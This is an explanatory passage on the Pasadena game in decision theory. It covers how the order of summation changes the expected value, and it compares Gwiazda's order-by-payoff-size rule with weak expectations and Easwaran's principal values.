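# Jeremy Gwiazda's "Orderly Expectations" and the Order of Summation in the Pasadena Game

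## What is the Pasadena game, and why does it have no expected value?

The Pasadena game is an imaginary gamble on coin tosses that the philosophers Nover and Hájek (2004) introduced in *Vexing expectations*. It is a well-known problem in decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Every payoff is finite, yet the usual method for working out what a gamble is worth gives no answer, because it requires adding numbers whose total depends on their order. In "Orderly Expectations" (*Mind*, 2014), Jeremy Gwiazda argues that one of those orders is the correct one.

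The usual way to value a bet is to calculate its expected value. Suppose a player rolls a die and wins 6 on a six, wins 3 on a four or a five, and loses 2 on anything lower. The probabilities are 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, 1 and −1, which add up to an expected value of 1, so a risk-neutral agent should be willing to pay up to 1 to play. The order of addition doesn't matter, because a finite list of numbers has the same sum in any order.

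An infinite list of numbers may have different totals when added in different orders. In *Decision theory without finite standard expected value*, Vallentyne and Lauwers (2014) therefore define a gamble as having a standard expected value only if its probability-weighted payoffs have the same total in every order. That total may be infinite, as it is in the older St Petersburg game, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* traces to Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1713. A player who first tosses heads on toss n wins 2ⁿ, so every weighted payoff equals 1 and the sum grows without limit. Because the game has no losses, the sum is infinite in every order.

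### The rules and the first sum

In the Pasadena game, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on toss n, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses that amount when n is even. Utility measures how much the outcome matters to the player, so pointing out that a rich person cares less about an extra dollar does not solve the problem.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Payoff | Payoff × probability | Running total |
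|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +2 | +1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | +8/3 | +1/3 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | 0.583 |
| 5 | 1/32 | +32/5 | +1/5 | 0.783 |

Most plays have small payoffs. The player wins something two times in three, and half the time wins exactly 2 units. Rare plays can have very large payoffs. If the first heads comes on toss 20, which has a probability of about one in a million, the player loses more than 52,000 units. Possible gains and losses are both unbounded.

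The probability of stopping at toss n is 1/2ⁿ, which cancels the 2ⁿ in the payoff and leaves 1/n with alternating signs. The weighted payoffs therefore form the alternating harmonic series, 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 and so on. Its running totals alternate above and below the natural logarithm of 2, written ln 2, which is about 0.693. The totals after an odd number of terms fall (1, 0.833, 0.783), those after an even number rise (0.5, 0.583, 0.617), and the gap between neighbours shrinks towards zero as both approach ln 2. They converge slowly, and after a hundred terms the total is 0.688.

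Added in the order of the tosses, the numbers total 0.69, but the same numbers can add up to something else in another order. The first total is therefore not enough to show that the game is worth 0.69.

### How the order changes the total

Without its minus signs, the series becomes 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + ..., which has no finite sum. The terms 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four terms, the eight after those, and so on, so the total eventually exceeds any number. The original series is conditionally convergent, meaning that it converges as listed but grows without limit when all its terms are made positive.

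The losses and the gains in the Pasadena series also have infinite totals when taken separately. The losses, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/6 and so on, are half of the sum just shown to be infinite, so their total is infinite too. The gains, 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 and so on, are larger term by term, so their total is also infinite. Vallentyne and Lauwers explain that a collection of terms has a sum that does not depend on order if its positive terms or its negative terms have a finite total. If both totals are infinite, it has no such sum. They contrast the Pasadena terms with a collection whose positive members are 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, and whose negative members are −1/2, −1/8, −1/32 and so on. The positive terms add up to 4/3 and the negative terms to −2/3, so the sum is 2/3 in any order. For the Pasadena game, the same calculation would give infinity minus infinity, which has no value.

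Lee's *A Puzzle about Sums* states a theorem by the nineteenth-century mathematician Bernhard Riemann that the terms of any conditionally convergent series can be reordered so that the series converges to any chosen number, or so that it diverges. To reach a chosen number, the proof adds positive terms until the total passes it, then adds negative terms until the total drops below it, and repeats.

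With zero as the target, the recipe for the Pasadena game starts with the gain of 1, which is already too high. Subtracting 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/8 brings the total to −0.042. The next gain, 1/3, lifts it to 0.292, and four more losses (1/10, 1/12, 1/14 and 1/16) take it to −0.026. Another gain and four more losses leave it at −0.018. The remaining terms can always bring the total back across zero, because the gains and the losses each have an infinite sum, and removing finitely many terms leaves that sum infinite. The total never misses the target by more than the size of the last term before a change of direction, and the terms shrink towards zero, so the total converges to zero. Each round uses at least one gain and one loss, so every term is eventually included. In this order, the game looks like a fair bet with an expected value of zero. If the target instead rose without limit from round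 to round, the same method would give an order in which the expected value looks infinite.

Simple repeating patterns also work. Vallentyne and Lauwers take two gains and then one loss each time:

(1 + 1/3 − 1/2) + (1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4) + (1/9 + 1/11 − 1/6) + …

After one bracket the total is 0.833, after two it is 0.926, after three 0.962. The limit is 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04, and a short calculation shows why. Write out the original series, whose sum is ln 2. Underneath it write the same series with every term halved and a zero in front of each term:

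1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + 1/7 − 1/8 + … = ln 2

0 + 1/2 + 0 − 1/4 + 0 + 1/6 + 0 − 1/8 + … = 0.5 ln 2

Adding the two lines column by column gives 0 in the second and sixth columns, −1/2 in the fourth, and −1/4 in the eighth. The result is 1 + 1/3 − 1/2 + 1/5 + 1/7 − 1/4 and so on, the two-gains-one-loss order, and its sum must be ln 2 plus half of ln 2. This series contains every term of the original exactly once, but the losses come later.

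The reverse pattern, one gain and then two losses, appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and adds up to half of ln 2, about 0.35. In general, a repeating pattern of p gains followed by q losses adds up to ln 2 plus half the logarithm of p/q. The total depends on how fast the gains enter the sum relative to the losses.

### Why this is a problem for decision theory

The Pasadena game has no expected value. One could say that this needs no further discussion, just as division by zero has no value and this is not a problem for arithmetic.

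Nover and Hájek think that this is too easy, because a person offered the game still has to accept or refuse. The description of the offer is complete, since the rules fix a payoff for every possible result and the coin fixes the probabilities. They tell a story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, about a casino that writes each outcome and its payoff on a separate card. Someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order. The player would surely say that the game is the same, since each card still lists the same outcome and payoff. But anyone who calculates the expectation by going through the cards in their new order may reach a different total.

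Lee's paper gives a physical version of the puzzle, taken from Øystein Linnebo. Someone puts iron balls weighing 1, 1/3, 1/5 of a kilogram and so on onto a scale, along with balloons that lift 1/2, 1/4, 1/6 of a kilogram and so on. It is very hard to believe that the total weight depends on the order in which the items are added. The thought behind the cards is similar, that how good a gamble is should not depend on the order in which its payoffs are listed.

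Nover and Hájek complain that decision theory gives no verdict where an agent needs one. Alan Baker, in *Putting Expectations in Order* (2007), replies that the problem is too many verdicts, which conflict. The disagreement seems to depend largely on how one states the theory. If expected value is defined as independent of order, the Pasadena game has none and the theory gives no verdict. If the theory only requires adding up the weighted payoffs as listed, the verdict depends on the order of the list. A player deciding whether to pay 0.9 for the game is stuck under both readings. The order of the tosses gives 0.69, so the price is too high, but the two-gains-one-loss order gives 1.04, so it is a bargain.

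The problem also goes beyond whether the fair price is 0.69 or 1.04. In *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), Christian Tarsney compares the Pasadena game with a sure payoff of 100. The game pays more than 100 in about one play out of 1,500, and there is no limit on the player's possible losses. Yet because the game's expectation is undefined, an agent who goes only by expected values may choose either option. The same is true if the sure payoff is a million, or a loss of a million.

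An otherwise ordinary option also has no expected value if it carries any chance of leading to the Pasadena game. Hájek and Michael Smithson, whose argument the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, call the St Petersburg game contagious because any option with a positive chance of leading to it has infinite expected value, however small the chance. Similarly, the sum for an option with a one-in-a-billion chance of leading to the Pasadena game includes a billionth of an infinite gain and a billionth of an infinite loss, both of which are still infinite.

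Hájek and Nover point out in *Perplexing expectations* (2006) that one can compare the St Petersburg game with shortened versions, which the casino calls off if no heads has appeared by the tenth toss, the eleventh, and so on. The full game is at least as good as each shortened one, and the values of the shortened games rise without limit, which gives a reason to value the full game above every finite price. This argument doesn't work for the Pasadena game, because calling it off early removes possible losses as well as possible gains, so the value of a shortened game is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the value of the full one.

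The most awkward case involves a second gamble, the Altadena game, which Nover and Hájek also introduced in 2004, as they recall in *Complex Expectations*. It uses the same coin and rules as the Pasadena game, but every payoff is one unit higher: 3 instead of 2, −1 instead of −2, 11/3 instead of 8/3, −3 instead of −4. By the principle of dominance, an option that pays more in every state is better, so the Altadena game is better than the Pasadena game.

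Expected value does not rank the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, even though Altadena always pays one unit more, because neither game has an expected value. Adding the Pasadena terms in the two-gains-one-loss order gives 1.04. The order that made the Pasadena terms sum to zero gives the Altadena game a total of 1, which is slightly less, because the probabilities add up to 1 in any order and the extra unit therefore contributes exactly 1. Using the same order for both games would always put Altadena ahead by 1, but the standard theory does not require this. Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, cite a 2008 result by Terrence Fine that the axioms of expected utility theory leave an agent free to prefer the Pasadena game to the Altadena game.

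Adding dominance to the theory settles this comparison but few others. Mark Colyvan proposed in 2006 that decision theory should accept dominance reasoning alongside expected value, and he argued that the question of whether to play the Pasadena game is ill-posed. In *Perplexing expectations*, Hájek and Nover hold that the question is well-posed, that the present axioms leave it open, and that further axioms might settle it. Dominance alone cannot settle it, at least when the alternative is a sure payoff. Whatever the sum, the game has some better outcomes and some worse ones, so neither option dominates the other.

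Nover and Hájek anticipated and rejected three replies in their first paper. Two would exclude the game. If decision theory covered only gambles with finitely many outcomes, there would be no infinite series to reorder. If utility had an upper and a lower limit, payoffs could not keep growing like 2ⁿ/n, and the weighted payoffs would have the same sum in every order. Sprenger and Heesen favour this second reply. The third, which Gwiazda defends, is to leave the game as it is and treat one order of addition as privileged.

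## In what order does Gwiazda say the terms should be added, and why?

Gwiazda argues against what he says is a widespread belief that the order determined by a game's mechanism gives the correct value. In the Pasadena game, that order seems to be the order of the tosses, because the coin can land heads on the first toss before it can on the second. Anyone looking for a privileged order will probably try this one first, and Vallentyne and Lauwers write that adding the terms this way "seems natural".

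Nover and Hájek reject every privileged order because reordering the table of payoffs leaves the game unchanged, as their story of the dropped cards illustrates. *A Weakest Pre-Expectation Semantics for Mixed-Sign Expectations* (2017), a computer science paper on programs that make random choices, argues similarly that there is no natural order in which to add up random outcomes, because they come only with probabilities.

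This is convincing about tables but less so about coins, because shuffling a table does not change when the tosses happen. A defender of the toss order could say that this timing is a real feature of the game, which the shuffled table leaves out. Baker's position also allows for a privileged order. In *Putting Expectations in Order*, he argues that standard decision theory is right to be sensitive to order, and if so, the task is to find the correct one.

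For games whose series is conditionally convergent, Gwiazda suggests that the proper method is to add the products of probability and payoff in increasing order of the payoffs' absolute values (their sizes, ignoring plus and minus signs). He suggests this after considering other attempts to value such games. He is firmer about mechanism order, saying he shows that summing in that order does not lead to the correct value.

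Both orders give ln 2 in the Pasadena game, because its first two payoffs, +2 and −2, have the same size and every later payoff is larger in size than the one before. The case against mechanism order therefore needs a game in which the two orders differ.

### The same gamble from a different machine

One way to make that case is to build a machine that produces the Pasadena outcomes in another sequence. For example, a machine could run through stages that are each assigned one outcome, in the sequence 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4 and so on, numbered by the original tosses. At each stage, the machine either stops and pays that outcome or moves on to the next.

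The designer wants every outcome to keep its original probability, so the chance of stopping at a stage must equal the outcome's probability divided by the chance that the machine reaches that stage. Outcome 1 has a probability of 1/2, so the machine stops at the first stage half the time. Outcome 3, which comes second, has a probability of 1/8. The machine reaches the second stage half the time, so its chance of stopping there must be 1/4. It reaches the third stage with a probability of 3/8. Outcome 2, which comes third, has a probability of 1/4, so the machine's chance of stopping there must be 2/3.

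| Stage | Original toss | Payoff | Chance of reaching the stage | Chance of stopping once there | Overall probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | +8/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1.333 |
| 3 | 2 | −2 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 0.833 |
| 4 | 5 | +32/5 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 1.033 |
| 5 | 7 | +128/7 | 3/32 | 1/12 | 1/128 | 1.176 |
| 6 | 4 | −4 | 11/128 | 8/11 | 1/16 | 0.926 |

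The products now come in the two-gains-one-loss order, which adds up to 1.5 ln 2, or about 1.04. If the price of playing is 0.9, someone who trusts mechanism order should refuse the coin game and accept the machine. Yet the coin and the machine give the same chance of every payoff. A player who saw only the winnings could not tell which one was in use, no matter how many times they played.

The same recipe works for any sequence of outcomes. By Riemann's theorem, a designer could therefore build a machine whose terms, added in mechanism order, sum to −1,000 or to infinity, without changing any payoff or probability. A designer could also use a wheel that gives half its rim to outcome 1, a quarter to outcome 2 and so on. A single spin would then determine the outcome, so the mechanism would provide no order in which to add the terms.

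Lauwers and Vallentyne (2011), in *Value without Absolute Convergence*, accept that time can support the toss order when the possible payoffs arrive at different times, as they would if someone tossed the coin once a day and paid a second after the first heads. But they also describe a version in which the second toss comes half an hour after the first and each later wait is half as long as the one before, so that all the tosses are over within an hour. The payoff arrives two hours after the start whatever the outcome, so the possible payoffs all have the same date even though the tosses come one after another.

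The machine is a problem for mechanism order because of a principle that Meacham, in *Difference Minimizing Theory*, calls Stochastic Equivalence. It says that if two acts offer the same chance of each amount of utility, either both are rationally permissible or neither is. Meacham finds this about as obvious as a principle can be. It is hard to see how using coins rather than dice could affect which gamble is in the player's interest.

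Meacham lists several philosophers who have argued against the principle, and discusses a proof by Seidenfeld and colleagues (2009) that it is inconsistent with some other plausible assumptions. A defender of mechanism order could reject the principle too, but that would only allow the coin and the machine to differ in value. It would not explain why running through the stages in a different sequence should make the gamble better by 0.35, which is hard to explain when the player receives the same payoffs with the same probabilities.

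### Adding by size

Gwiazda's order depends only on the payoffs, so redesigning the machine doesn't change it. He arranges the payoffs by absolute value, from smallest to largest, then multiplies each payoff by its probability and adds the products in that order. If the running totals approach a number, that number is the value of the game.

The Altadena game pays 3, −1, 11/3, −3, 7.4, −9.67 and so on. In order of absolute size, the loss of 1 comes first, then the gain and the loss of 3, then the gain of 11/3. From the fifth toss onwards, the order of size is the same as the order of the tosses. Rearranging the first four terms doesn't change the limit, and the extra unit on every payoff adds 1, so the sum is 1 + ln 2, or about 1.69. Gwiazda's rule therefore correctly values Altadena at exactly one unit more than Pasadena.

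The rule gives no answer for the alternating St Petersburg game, which Baker introduced in *Putting Expectations in Order*. It has the payoffs of the St Petersburg game with alternating signs, so the player wins 2, loses 4, wins 8, loses 16 and so on. The products of payoff and probability are 1, −1, 1, −1 and so on, and the running totals alternate between 1 and 0. The payoffs are already in order of size, so Gwiazda's rule leaves the order unchanged. Baker considers the game genuinely paradoxical because standard decision theory assigns it no value even with restrictions on the order of summing. One could average the two totals and call the game worth 1/2, but that would be a new rule. Gwiazda's proposal covers conditionally convergent series, whose terms must shrink towards zero, so the game isn't a counterexample to it. But the game does show that choosing an order won't settle every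 game of this kind.

Gwiazda's rule can also give different values to games with the same products. Suppose the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, as before, but the payoffs are now +2, +4/3, −4, +16/5, +32/7, −16 and so on, chosen so that the products are 1, 1/3, −1/2, 1/5, 1/7, −1/4 and so on. These are the Pasadena products, each appearing once. But here the order of payoff size is close to the two-gains-one-loss order, with only some neighbours swapped, so the sum is 1.5 ln 2. The rule therefore values this game at about 1.04 and the Pasadena game at about 0.69.

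Unlike the machine, the new game does not offer the same payoffs with the same probabilities as the coin. A player can never lose exactly 2 in the new game, but does so in a quarter of Pasadena plays. Meacham distinguishes Stochastic Equivalence from the stronger principle that any two gambles with matching products deserve the same verdict, and defends only the first. Gwiazda needs the same distinction, because if only the products mattered, the size of the payoffs could not be used to choose an order.

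When payoffs are equal in size, the result can depend on whether they are added in the same step or one at a time. The single tie in the Pasadena game does not affect the sum, but Lauwers and Vallentyne describe a game in which ties matter. The player wins or loses 4 with a probability of 1/4 each, wins or loses 8 with a probability of 1/8 each, and so on, so each payoff multiplied by its probability is 1 or −1. Adding each gain in the same step as the loss of equal size keeps the total at 0, while adding them one at a time, starting with the gain, gives totals of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Lauwers and Vallentyne give the game a value of 0 because it is symmetric around zero. Adding payoffs in increasing order of size gives that value only if tied payoffs are added in the same step.

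Two replies to Gwiazda appeared in the same issue of *Mind*. Kenny Easwaran showed that the rule assigns no value to many gambles that have ordinary expected values, and amended it slightly. Alan Hájek replied in *Unexpected Expectations* (2014).

### One order or many?

Lauwers and Vallentyne also use the size of the payoffs to rule out some orders, but they don't settle on one. They plot each outcome on a strip, with its payoff as the horizontal position and its probability, between 0 and 1, as the height. To value a game, they mark off a region of the strip, multiply each outcome's payoff by its probability, and add the products for the outcomes inside the region. They then keep enlarging the region so that each outcome eventually falls inside it.

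They set two conditions on the regions. Each region must be convex, without holes or dents, so that nobody can skip an outcome and add it later. Each must also be symmetric around a fixed centre, so that the regions cannot spread faster towards the gains than towards the losses. If every permitted way of enlarging the region gives the same number, that number is the game's value. Otherwise, the value is partly or wholly indeterminate.

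Gwiazda's order meets both conditions. It corresponds to a band across the strip from −L to L, with L growing. Another permitted method also sets a minimum probability for the outcomes it counts, and lowers that minimum towards zero. The choice between these methods makes no difference for the Pasadena game, because its larger payoffs are less probable. Lauwers and Vallentyne prove that all permitted methods give ln 2.

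Lauwers and Vallentyne then modify the game so that the methods disagree. The 1/2 chance of winning 2 becomes a 1/4 chance of winning 1.99 and a 1/4 chance of winning 2.01. The 1/8 chance of winning 8/3 becomes eight 1/64 chances of winning amounts very close to 8/3, which average 8/3. They divide the later gains into ever more pieces and leave the losses alone. Adding by size still gives ln 2, since the payoffs have hardly changed. But each piece has a lower probability than the original gain, so a method that starts with the more probable outcomes adds the gains later. Its series is 1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 and so on, which adds up to half of ln 2. They conclude that the modified game is worth at least 0.35 and at most 0.69, and that there may be no more precise fact about its value.

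They admit that this is strange, because each change on its own leaves the game exactly as good as before. They argue that infinitely many harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose each day in an endless row has one unit of value, and we move the first day's unit to the second day, then both units to the third, and so on. No single step loses any value, but in the limit every day is left with zero. This is a fair reply to the charge of inconsistency, but it doesn't show that probability should affect the order. A player would hardly notice that a win of 2 had become 1.99 or 2.01, and Gwiazda's rule gives the same value before and after. In this example, the rule seems better than the more cautious proposal.

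Lauwers and Vallentyne also discuss a game with the payoffs of Baker's alternating game. They call its value radically indeterminate because, they say, a suitable starting point can make the total as high or as low as one likes. Their own conditions seem to give a less extreme result. Moving the centre of the regions separates the cut-offs for gains and losses by a limited amount, while the gaps between the payoffs keep growing. Eventually there is at most one payoff between the two cut-offs, and the total is always 0 or 1.

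### Why should gains and losses of equal size enter together?

Payoffs already have an order, from worst to best. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), which assigns infinite expectations to gambles such as the St Petersburg game, goes through the utility levels in that order and adds up what each contributes. But the Pasadena game has no worst payoff, so the sum has to start somewhere in the middle and work outwards in both directions. Gwiazda's rule moves at the same speed in each direction.

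For the Pasadena game, the relative speeds at which the limits on gains and losses rise hardly matter. Suppose someone counts losses up to a limit L but gains up to 1,000 times L. Payoffs roughly double with each toss, so the higher limit lets in only about five extra gains at any stage. Each extra gain multiplied by its probability shrinks towards zero as L grows, so the sum is still ln 2. Getting 1.5 ln 2 would take a much more lopsided rule, such as counting gains up to L² and losses only up to L.

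Other games are more sensitive to the limits on gains and losses. Suppose the player can win or lose any positive whole number k, each with probability 0.304/k². Multiplying the payoffs by their probabilities gives 0.304/k and −0.304/k. If the limits are equal, these terms cancel and the game is worth 0. If the limit is L for losses and 2L for gains, nothing cancels the gains between L and 2L. They contribute about 0.21 however large L becomes, so the game looks worth 0.21. The answer depends entirely on treating gains and losses of equal size together.

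Lauwers and Vallentyne would exclude the second method because the midpoint between −L and 2L moves as L grows. They motivate their symmetry condition with the example of a person who has always been alive and always will be, and whose life has a value of −1 on every past day and 2 on every future day. The total falls without limit if we count three past days for each future day, but rises without limit if we count equally in both directions. They think the second result is the right one for such a life.

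Lauwers and Vallentyne are least sure of the step from days to payoffs. Some versions of utilitarianism give each person's benefit a weight and add up the weighted benefits. That sum has the same form as an expected value, yet Lauwers and Vallentyne see no reason to add its terms in order of the size of the benefits. They think gambles are different, but say they have no compelling argument for this. They suggest that a natural way to value a gamble is to work out its expected value on the condition that the payoff is no larger than some limit, and then raise the limit. This makes adding payoffs in order of size seem reasonable, but it doesn't show that the limit has to be the same for gains and losses.

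Measuring size from zero raises a further difficulty, because Vallentyne and Lauwers, like most decision theorists, assume a scale of utility on which only differences matter and the zero point is conventional. In the symmetric game with gains and losses of 4, 8, 16 and so on, adding one unit to every payoff turns the first four into −3, 5, −7 and 9 and breaks all the ties. The running totals are then −0.75, 0.5, −0.375 and 0.75, and they eventually alternate between values near 0 and values near 1. So Gwiazda's method, with tied payoffs taken together, gives 0 for the original game but no answer for a game that always pays exactly one unit more. This problem does not arise in the Altadena game, because its products shrink towards zero.

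By 2014, Vallentyne and Lauwers had a different reason to add the products in order of size. Easwaran had proposed valuing a gamble by what its average payoff tends to be over a very large number of plays, and they had come to find this compelling. When this method gives a finite value, adding the products in increasing order of absolute payoff gives the same value.

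## How does Gwiazda's sum relate to Easwaran's weak expectations and principal values?

Easwaran's method starts from repeated play. A casino can rely on expected values because the average result of a great many bets is usually close to the expected value of one. If a game has no expected value, one can still ask how its average payoff behaves as the number of plays grows. In *Strong and weak expectations*, Easwaran (2008) suggested that it might be reasonable to let this behavior constrain the value of a single play. He was responding to Fine's result that the standard axioms are consistent with any value for the Pasadena game.

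### The two laws of large numbers

Two theorems relate the expected value of a game, when it has one, to the average payoff over n independent plays. By the strong law of large numbers, the average converges to the expected value with probability 1 as n grows. By the weak law, the probability that the average is within any fixed margin of the expected value, however small, approaches 1 as n grows.

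Under the strong law, the average over an endless run of plays eventually comes within the margin and stays there. The weak law guarantees only that the average after a large number of plays, fixed in advance, will very probably be within the margin. The average may leave the margin later, as long as it is unlikely to be outside the margin at any particular late time.

Easwaran turned these laws into definitions, which Vallentyne and Lauwers set out. A number is a game's strong expectation if the average payoff converges to it with probability 1 as the number of plays grows. It is the weak expectation if, for every positive margin, the probability that the average is within that margin of the number approaches 1. Neither definition requires summing a series, so there is no order of addition to choose.

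Every strong expectation is also a weak expectation. But a game has a finite strong expectation only when it has a finite standard expected value, and the two are then equal. Vallentyne and Lauwers base this result on Rick Durrett's probability textbook. The Pasadena game has no finite standard expected value, so it has no finite strong expectation.

### What happens to the Pasadena average

Easwaran proved that, with probability 1, the average payoff over repeated plays of the Pasadena game will eventually take both arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low values, as Sprenger and Heesen report. This seems hard to reconcile with his other result, that the probability of the average being close to ln 2 after n plays approaches 1 as n grows.

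A rough calculation shows how both can be true. A single play moves the average by about one unit only if its payoff is about as large as the number of plays so far. In a thousand plays, the chance of at least one gain or loss of more than a thousand is about 11%. The chance of one larger than a million in a million plays is about 6%, and for a billion it is about 3%. So if the number of plays is fixed in advance, a larger number makes it less likely that one enormous payoff has moved the average much.

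For a player who never stops, however, the average payoff never settles. To find the expected number of plays whose payoff is larger in size than the number of plays so far, we add up the chance of this for each play. The total differs by at most 1 from the expected size of a single payoff, ignoring its sign, which for the Pasadena game is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., an infinite sum. Because the plays are independent, the second Borel–Cantelli lemma then implies that such payoffs keep occurring forever, with probability 1. They are rare, and the expected number between the thousandth play and the millionth is only about one half. But the same reasoning applies to payoffs a hundred times larger than the number of plays so far, and to gains and losses separately, so large gains and losses keep disturbing the average.

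Sprenger and Heesen also show simulated runs, in which the Pasadena average is typically near 0.69 and the Altadena average near 1.69. The Altadena game raises every Pasadena payoff by one unit, which raises every average by one unit, so weak expectations rank it above the Pasadena game without a separate principle of dominance. Weak expectations also deal with the problem of contagion. Vallentyne and Lauwers point out that once the Pasadena game has a value of ln 2, a chance of playing it causes no special difficulty. A one-in-a-billion chance adds about 0.69 billionths of a unit to an option's value.

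### How repeated play leads to the order of size

Vallentyne and Lauwers take from Durrett and from William Feller a theorem that makes weak expectations easy to calculate. It uses truncated means. To find one, we choose a limit, replace every payoff larger than the limit in size by zero, and work out the expected value of what is left. This value always exists, because the remaining payoffs are bounded. A game has a finite weak expectation v exactly when it meets two conditions:

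1. The game has thin tails, meaning that x times the probability of a payoff larger than x in size goes to zero as x grows.
2. The truncated means converge to v as the limit rises.

The number of plays sets the truncation limit. In n plays, the expected number of payoffs larger than n in size is n times the probability of such a payoff. With thin tails, this goes to zero as n grows, so for large n there will very probably be no such payoffs, and replacing them with zero would leave the average unchanged. Thin tails also keep the smaller payoffs from varying too much, so their average is very probably close to the truncated mean for the limit n. If the truncated means approach a number, so does the typical average.

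The Pasadena game passes both tests. From the second toss on, the probability of a payoff larger than 2ⁿ/n in size is 1/2ⁿ, and multiplying that size by the probability gives 1/n. As x grows from one payoff size to the next, the probability stays the same, so the product climbs to almost 2/(n+1) before dropping. Both 1/n and 2/(n+1) go to zero as n grows, so the tails are thin.

For the second condition, a limit of 2 includes the gain of 2 and the loss of 2, a limit of 3 adds the gain of 8/3, a limit of 4 adds the loss of 4, and so on. The truncated means are therefore running totals of the alternating harmonic series, which converge to ln 2.

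They are also the running totals in Gwiazda's order, because raising the limit adds payoffs in increasing order of absolute value, with tied payoffs entering together. Vallentyne and Lauwers note that the theorem therefore bases the weak expectation on adding the products in that order, and they contrast this with Nover and Hájek's view that no order is privileged.

This supports Gwiazda's order whether or not anyone finds it natural, because the order follows from a fact about averages, which depend only on the payoffs and their probabilities. The machine that produces the Pasadena outcomes in the two-gains-one-loss sequence has the same long-run average as the coin. Someone who pays 0.9 for each of a very large number of plays will very probably lose about 0.2 per play with either device, even though the terms total 1.04 when added in the machine's order, which makes a price of 0.9 look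 attractive.

Repeated play also helps with the question of why gains and losses of equal size should enter the sum together. Suppose we count losses up to L but gains up to 2L. The extra gains lie between L and 2L, so they contribute at most 2L times the probability of a payoff larger than L. With thin tails, this bound goes to zero as L grows. The same holds for any other fixed ratio between the limits, so equal limits need no special defence here. The ratio did matter in the game where the player wins or loses any whole number k with probability 0.304/k². In that game, x times the probability of a gain or loss larger than x approaches about 0.61, so the tails are not thin and there is no weak expectation.

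A game can have thin tails and still lack a weak expectation. Vallentyne and Lauwers keep the sizes and probabilities of the Pasadena payoffs but change the signs, so the payoffs start 2, −2, −8/3, 4 and 32/5. Each payoff has the same sign as the one before unless that would take the truncated mean below 0 or above 1. The truncated means then move up and down between 0 and 1 forever, and the typical average moves with them. Adding by size gives no single total either. Vallentyne and Lauwers suggest that the game is worth at least 0 and at most 1, and that its long-run behaviour doesn't determine a more precise value.

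In another variant, Vallentyne and Lauwers multiply each Pasadena gain by 1.01 and leave the losses unchanged. The tails are still thin, but the truncated means grow without limit because the gains have an infinite total, and 1% of that total is also infinite. Vallentyne and Lauwers conclude that the game has an infinite weak expectation. The growth is so slow that the extra 1% adds one unit to the truncated mean only after about 10⁸⁶ different gains have entered the sum.

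Vallentyne and Lauwers build their theory on weak expectations, but only Vallentyne finds the principle compelling in general. Lauwers accepts it for one-stage lotteries but not for compound ones, as they explain in a footnote.

### Easwaran's reply to Gwiazda

Easwaran replied to Gwiazda in *Mind* with *Principal Values and Weak Expectations* (2014). According to the abstract on PhilArchive, he shows that Gwiazda's method gives no value for many gambles that have ordinary expected values.

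For example, suppose a game pays 1/k with probability 1/2ᵏ for each positive integer k. Every payoff is positive and at most 1, so the expected value exists. (By coincidence, it is also ln 2.) But we can't add the products in increasing order of payoff, because there is no smallest payoff to start from.

In other games the list begins but never reaches some of the payoffs. Suppose the player wins 2 with probability 1/2, and 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on with probabilities 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and so on. Infinitely many payoffs are smaller than 2 and come before it in the list, so the running totals never include it. The totals converge to about 0.15, although the expected value is about 1.15.

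Gwiazda could reply that his rule is only for conditionally convergent games and that the standard method covers the others, but a coin toss can combine the two kinds. If heads leads to the Pasadena game and tails to the game that pays 1/k, the combined game has no standard expected value and no smallest payoff, so neither method gives an answer. The combined game does have a weak expectation of ln 2, as do both of the games that make it up.

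Easwaran's repair is a slight modification based on the Cauchy principal value, which assigns a value to certain integrals that have none in the ordinary sense. The principal value of a game is the number that its truncated means approach as the limit on payoff size rises. Calculating it does not require adding the payoffs one at a time. In the game that pays 1/k, a limit of 1 includes all the payoffs at once, and their expected value is well defined because they are bounded. In the game with a prize of 2, a limit of 2 includes all the payoffs.

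The abstract describes the result as a proper extension of both Gwiazda's method and the method of weak expectations. This means it agrees with each method wherever that method gives an answer, and also covers games that method does not. The table compares the methods on five games.

| Game | Standard expected value | Sum in order of size | Weak expectation | Principal value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
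| 1/k with probability 1/2ᵏ | ln 2 | none | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| Pasadena | none | ln 2 | ln 2 | ln 2 |
| 2, −3, 4, −5, ... with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20, ... | none | ln 2 | none | ln 2 |
| Symmetric St Petersburg | none | 0 if tied payoffs enter together | none | 0 |
| Symmetric St Petersburg with 1 added to every payoff | none | none | none | none |

### Where principal values and weak expectations part

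In the game with payoffs 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, the probability of the nth payoff is 1/(n(n+1)). Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, as in the Pasadena game, and the payoffs are in order of absolute value. Gwiazda's rule and the principal value both give ln 2. But large payoffs are much more likely than in the Pasadena game. The probability of a payoff larger than n in absolute value is 1/n, so n times that probability is always 1 and the tails are not thin.

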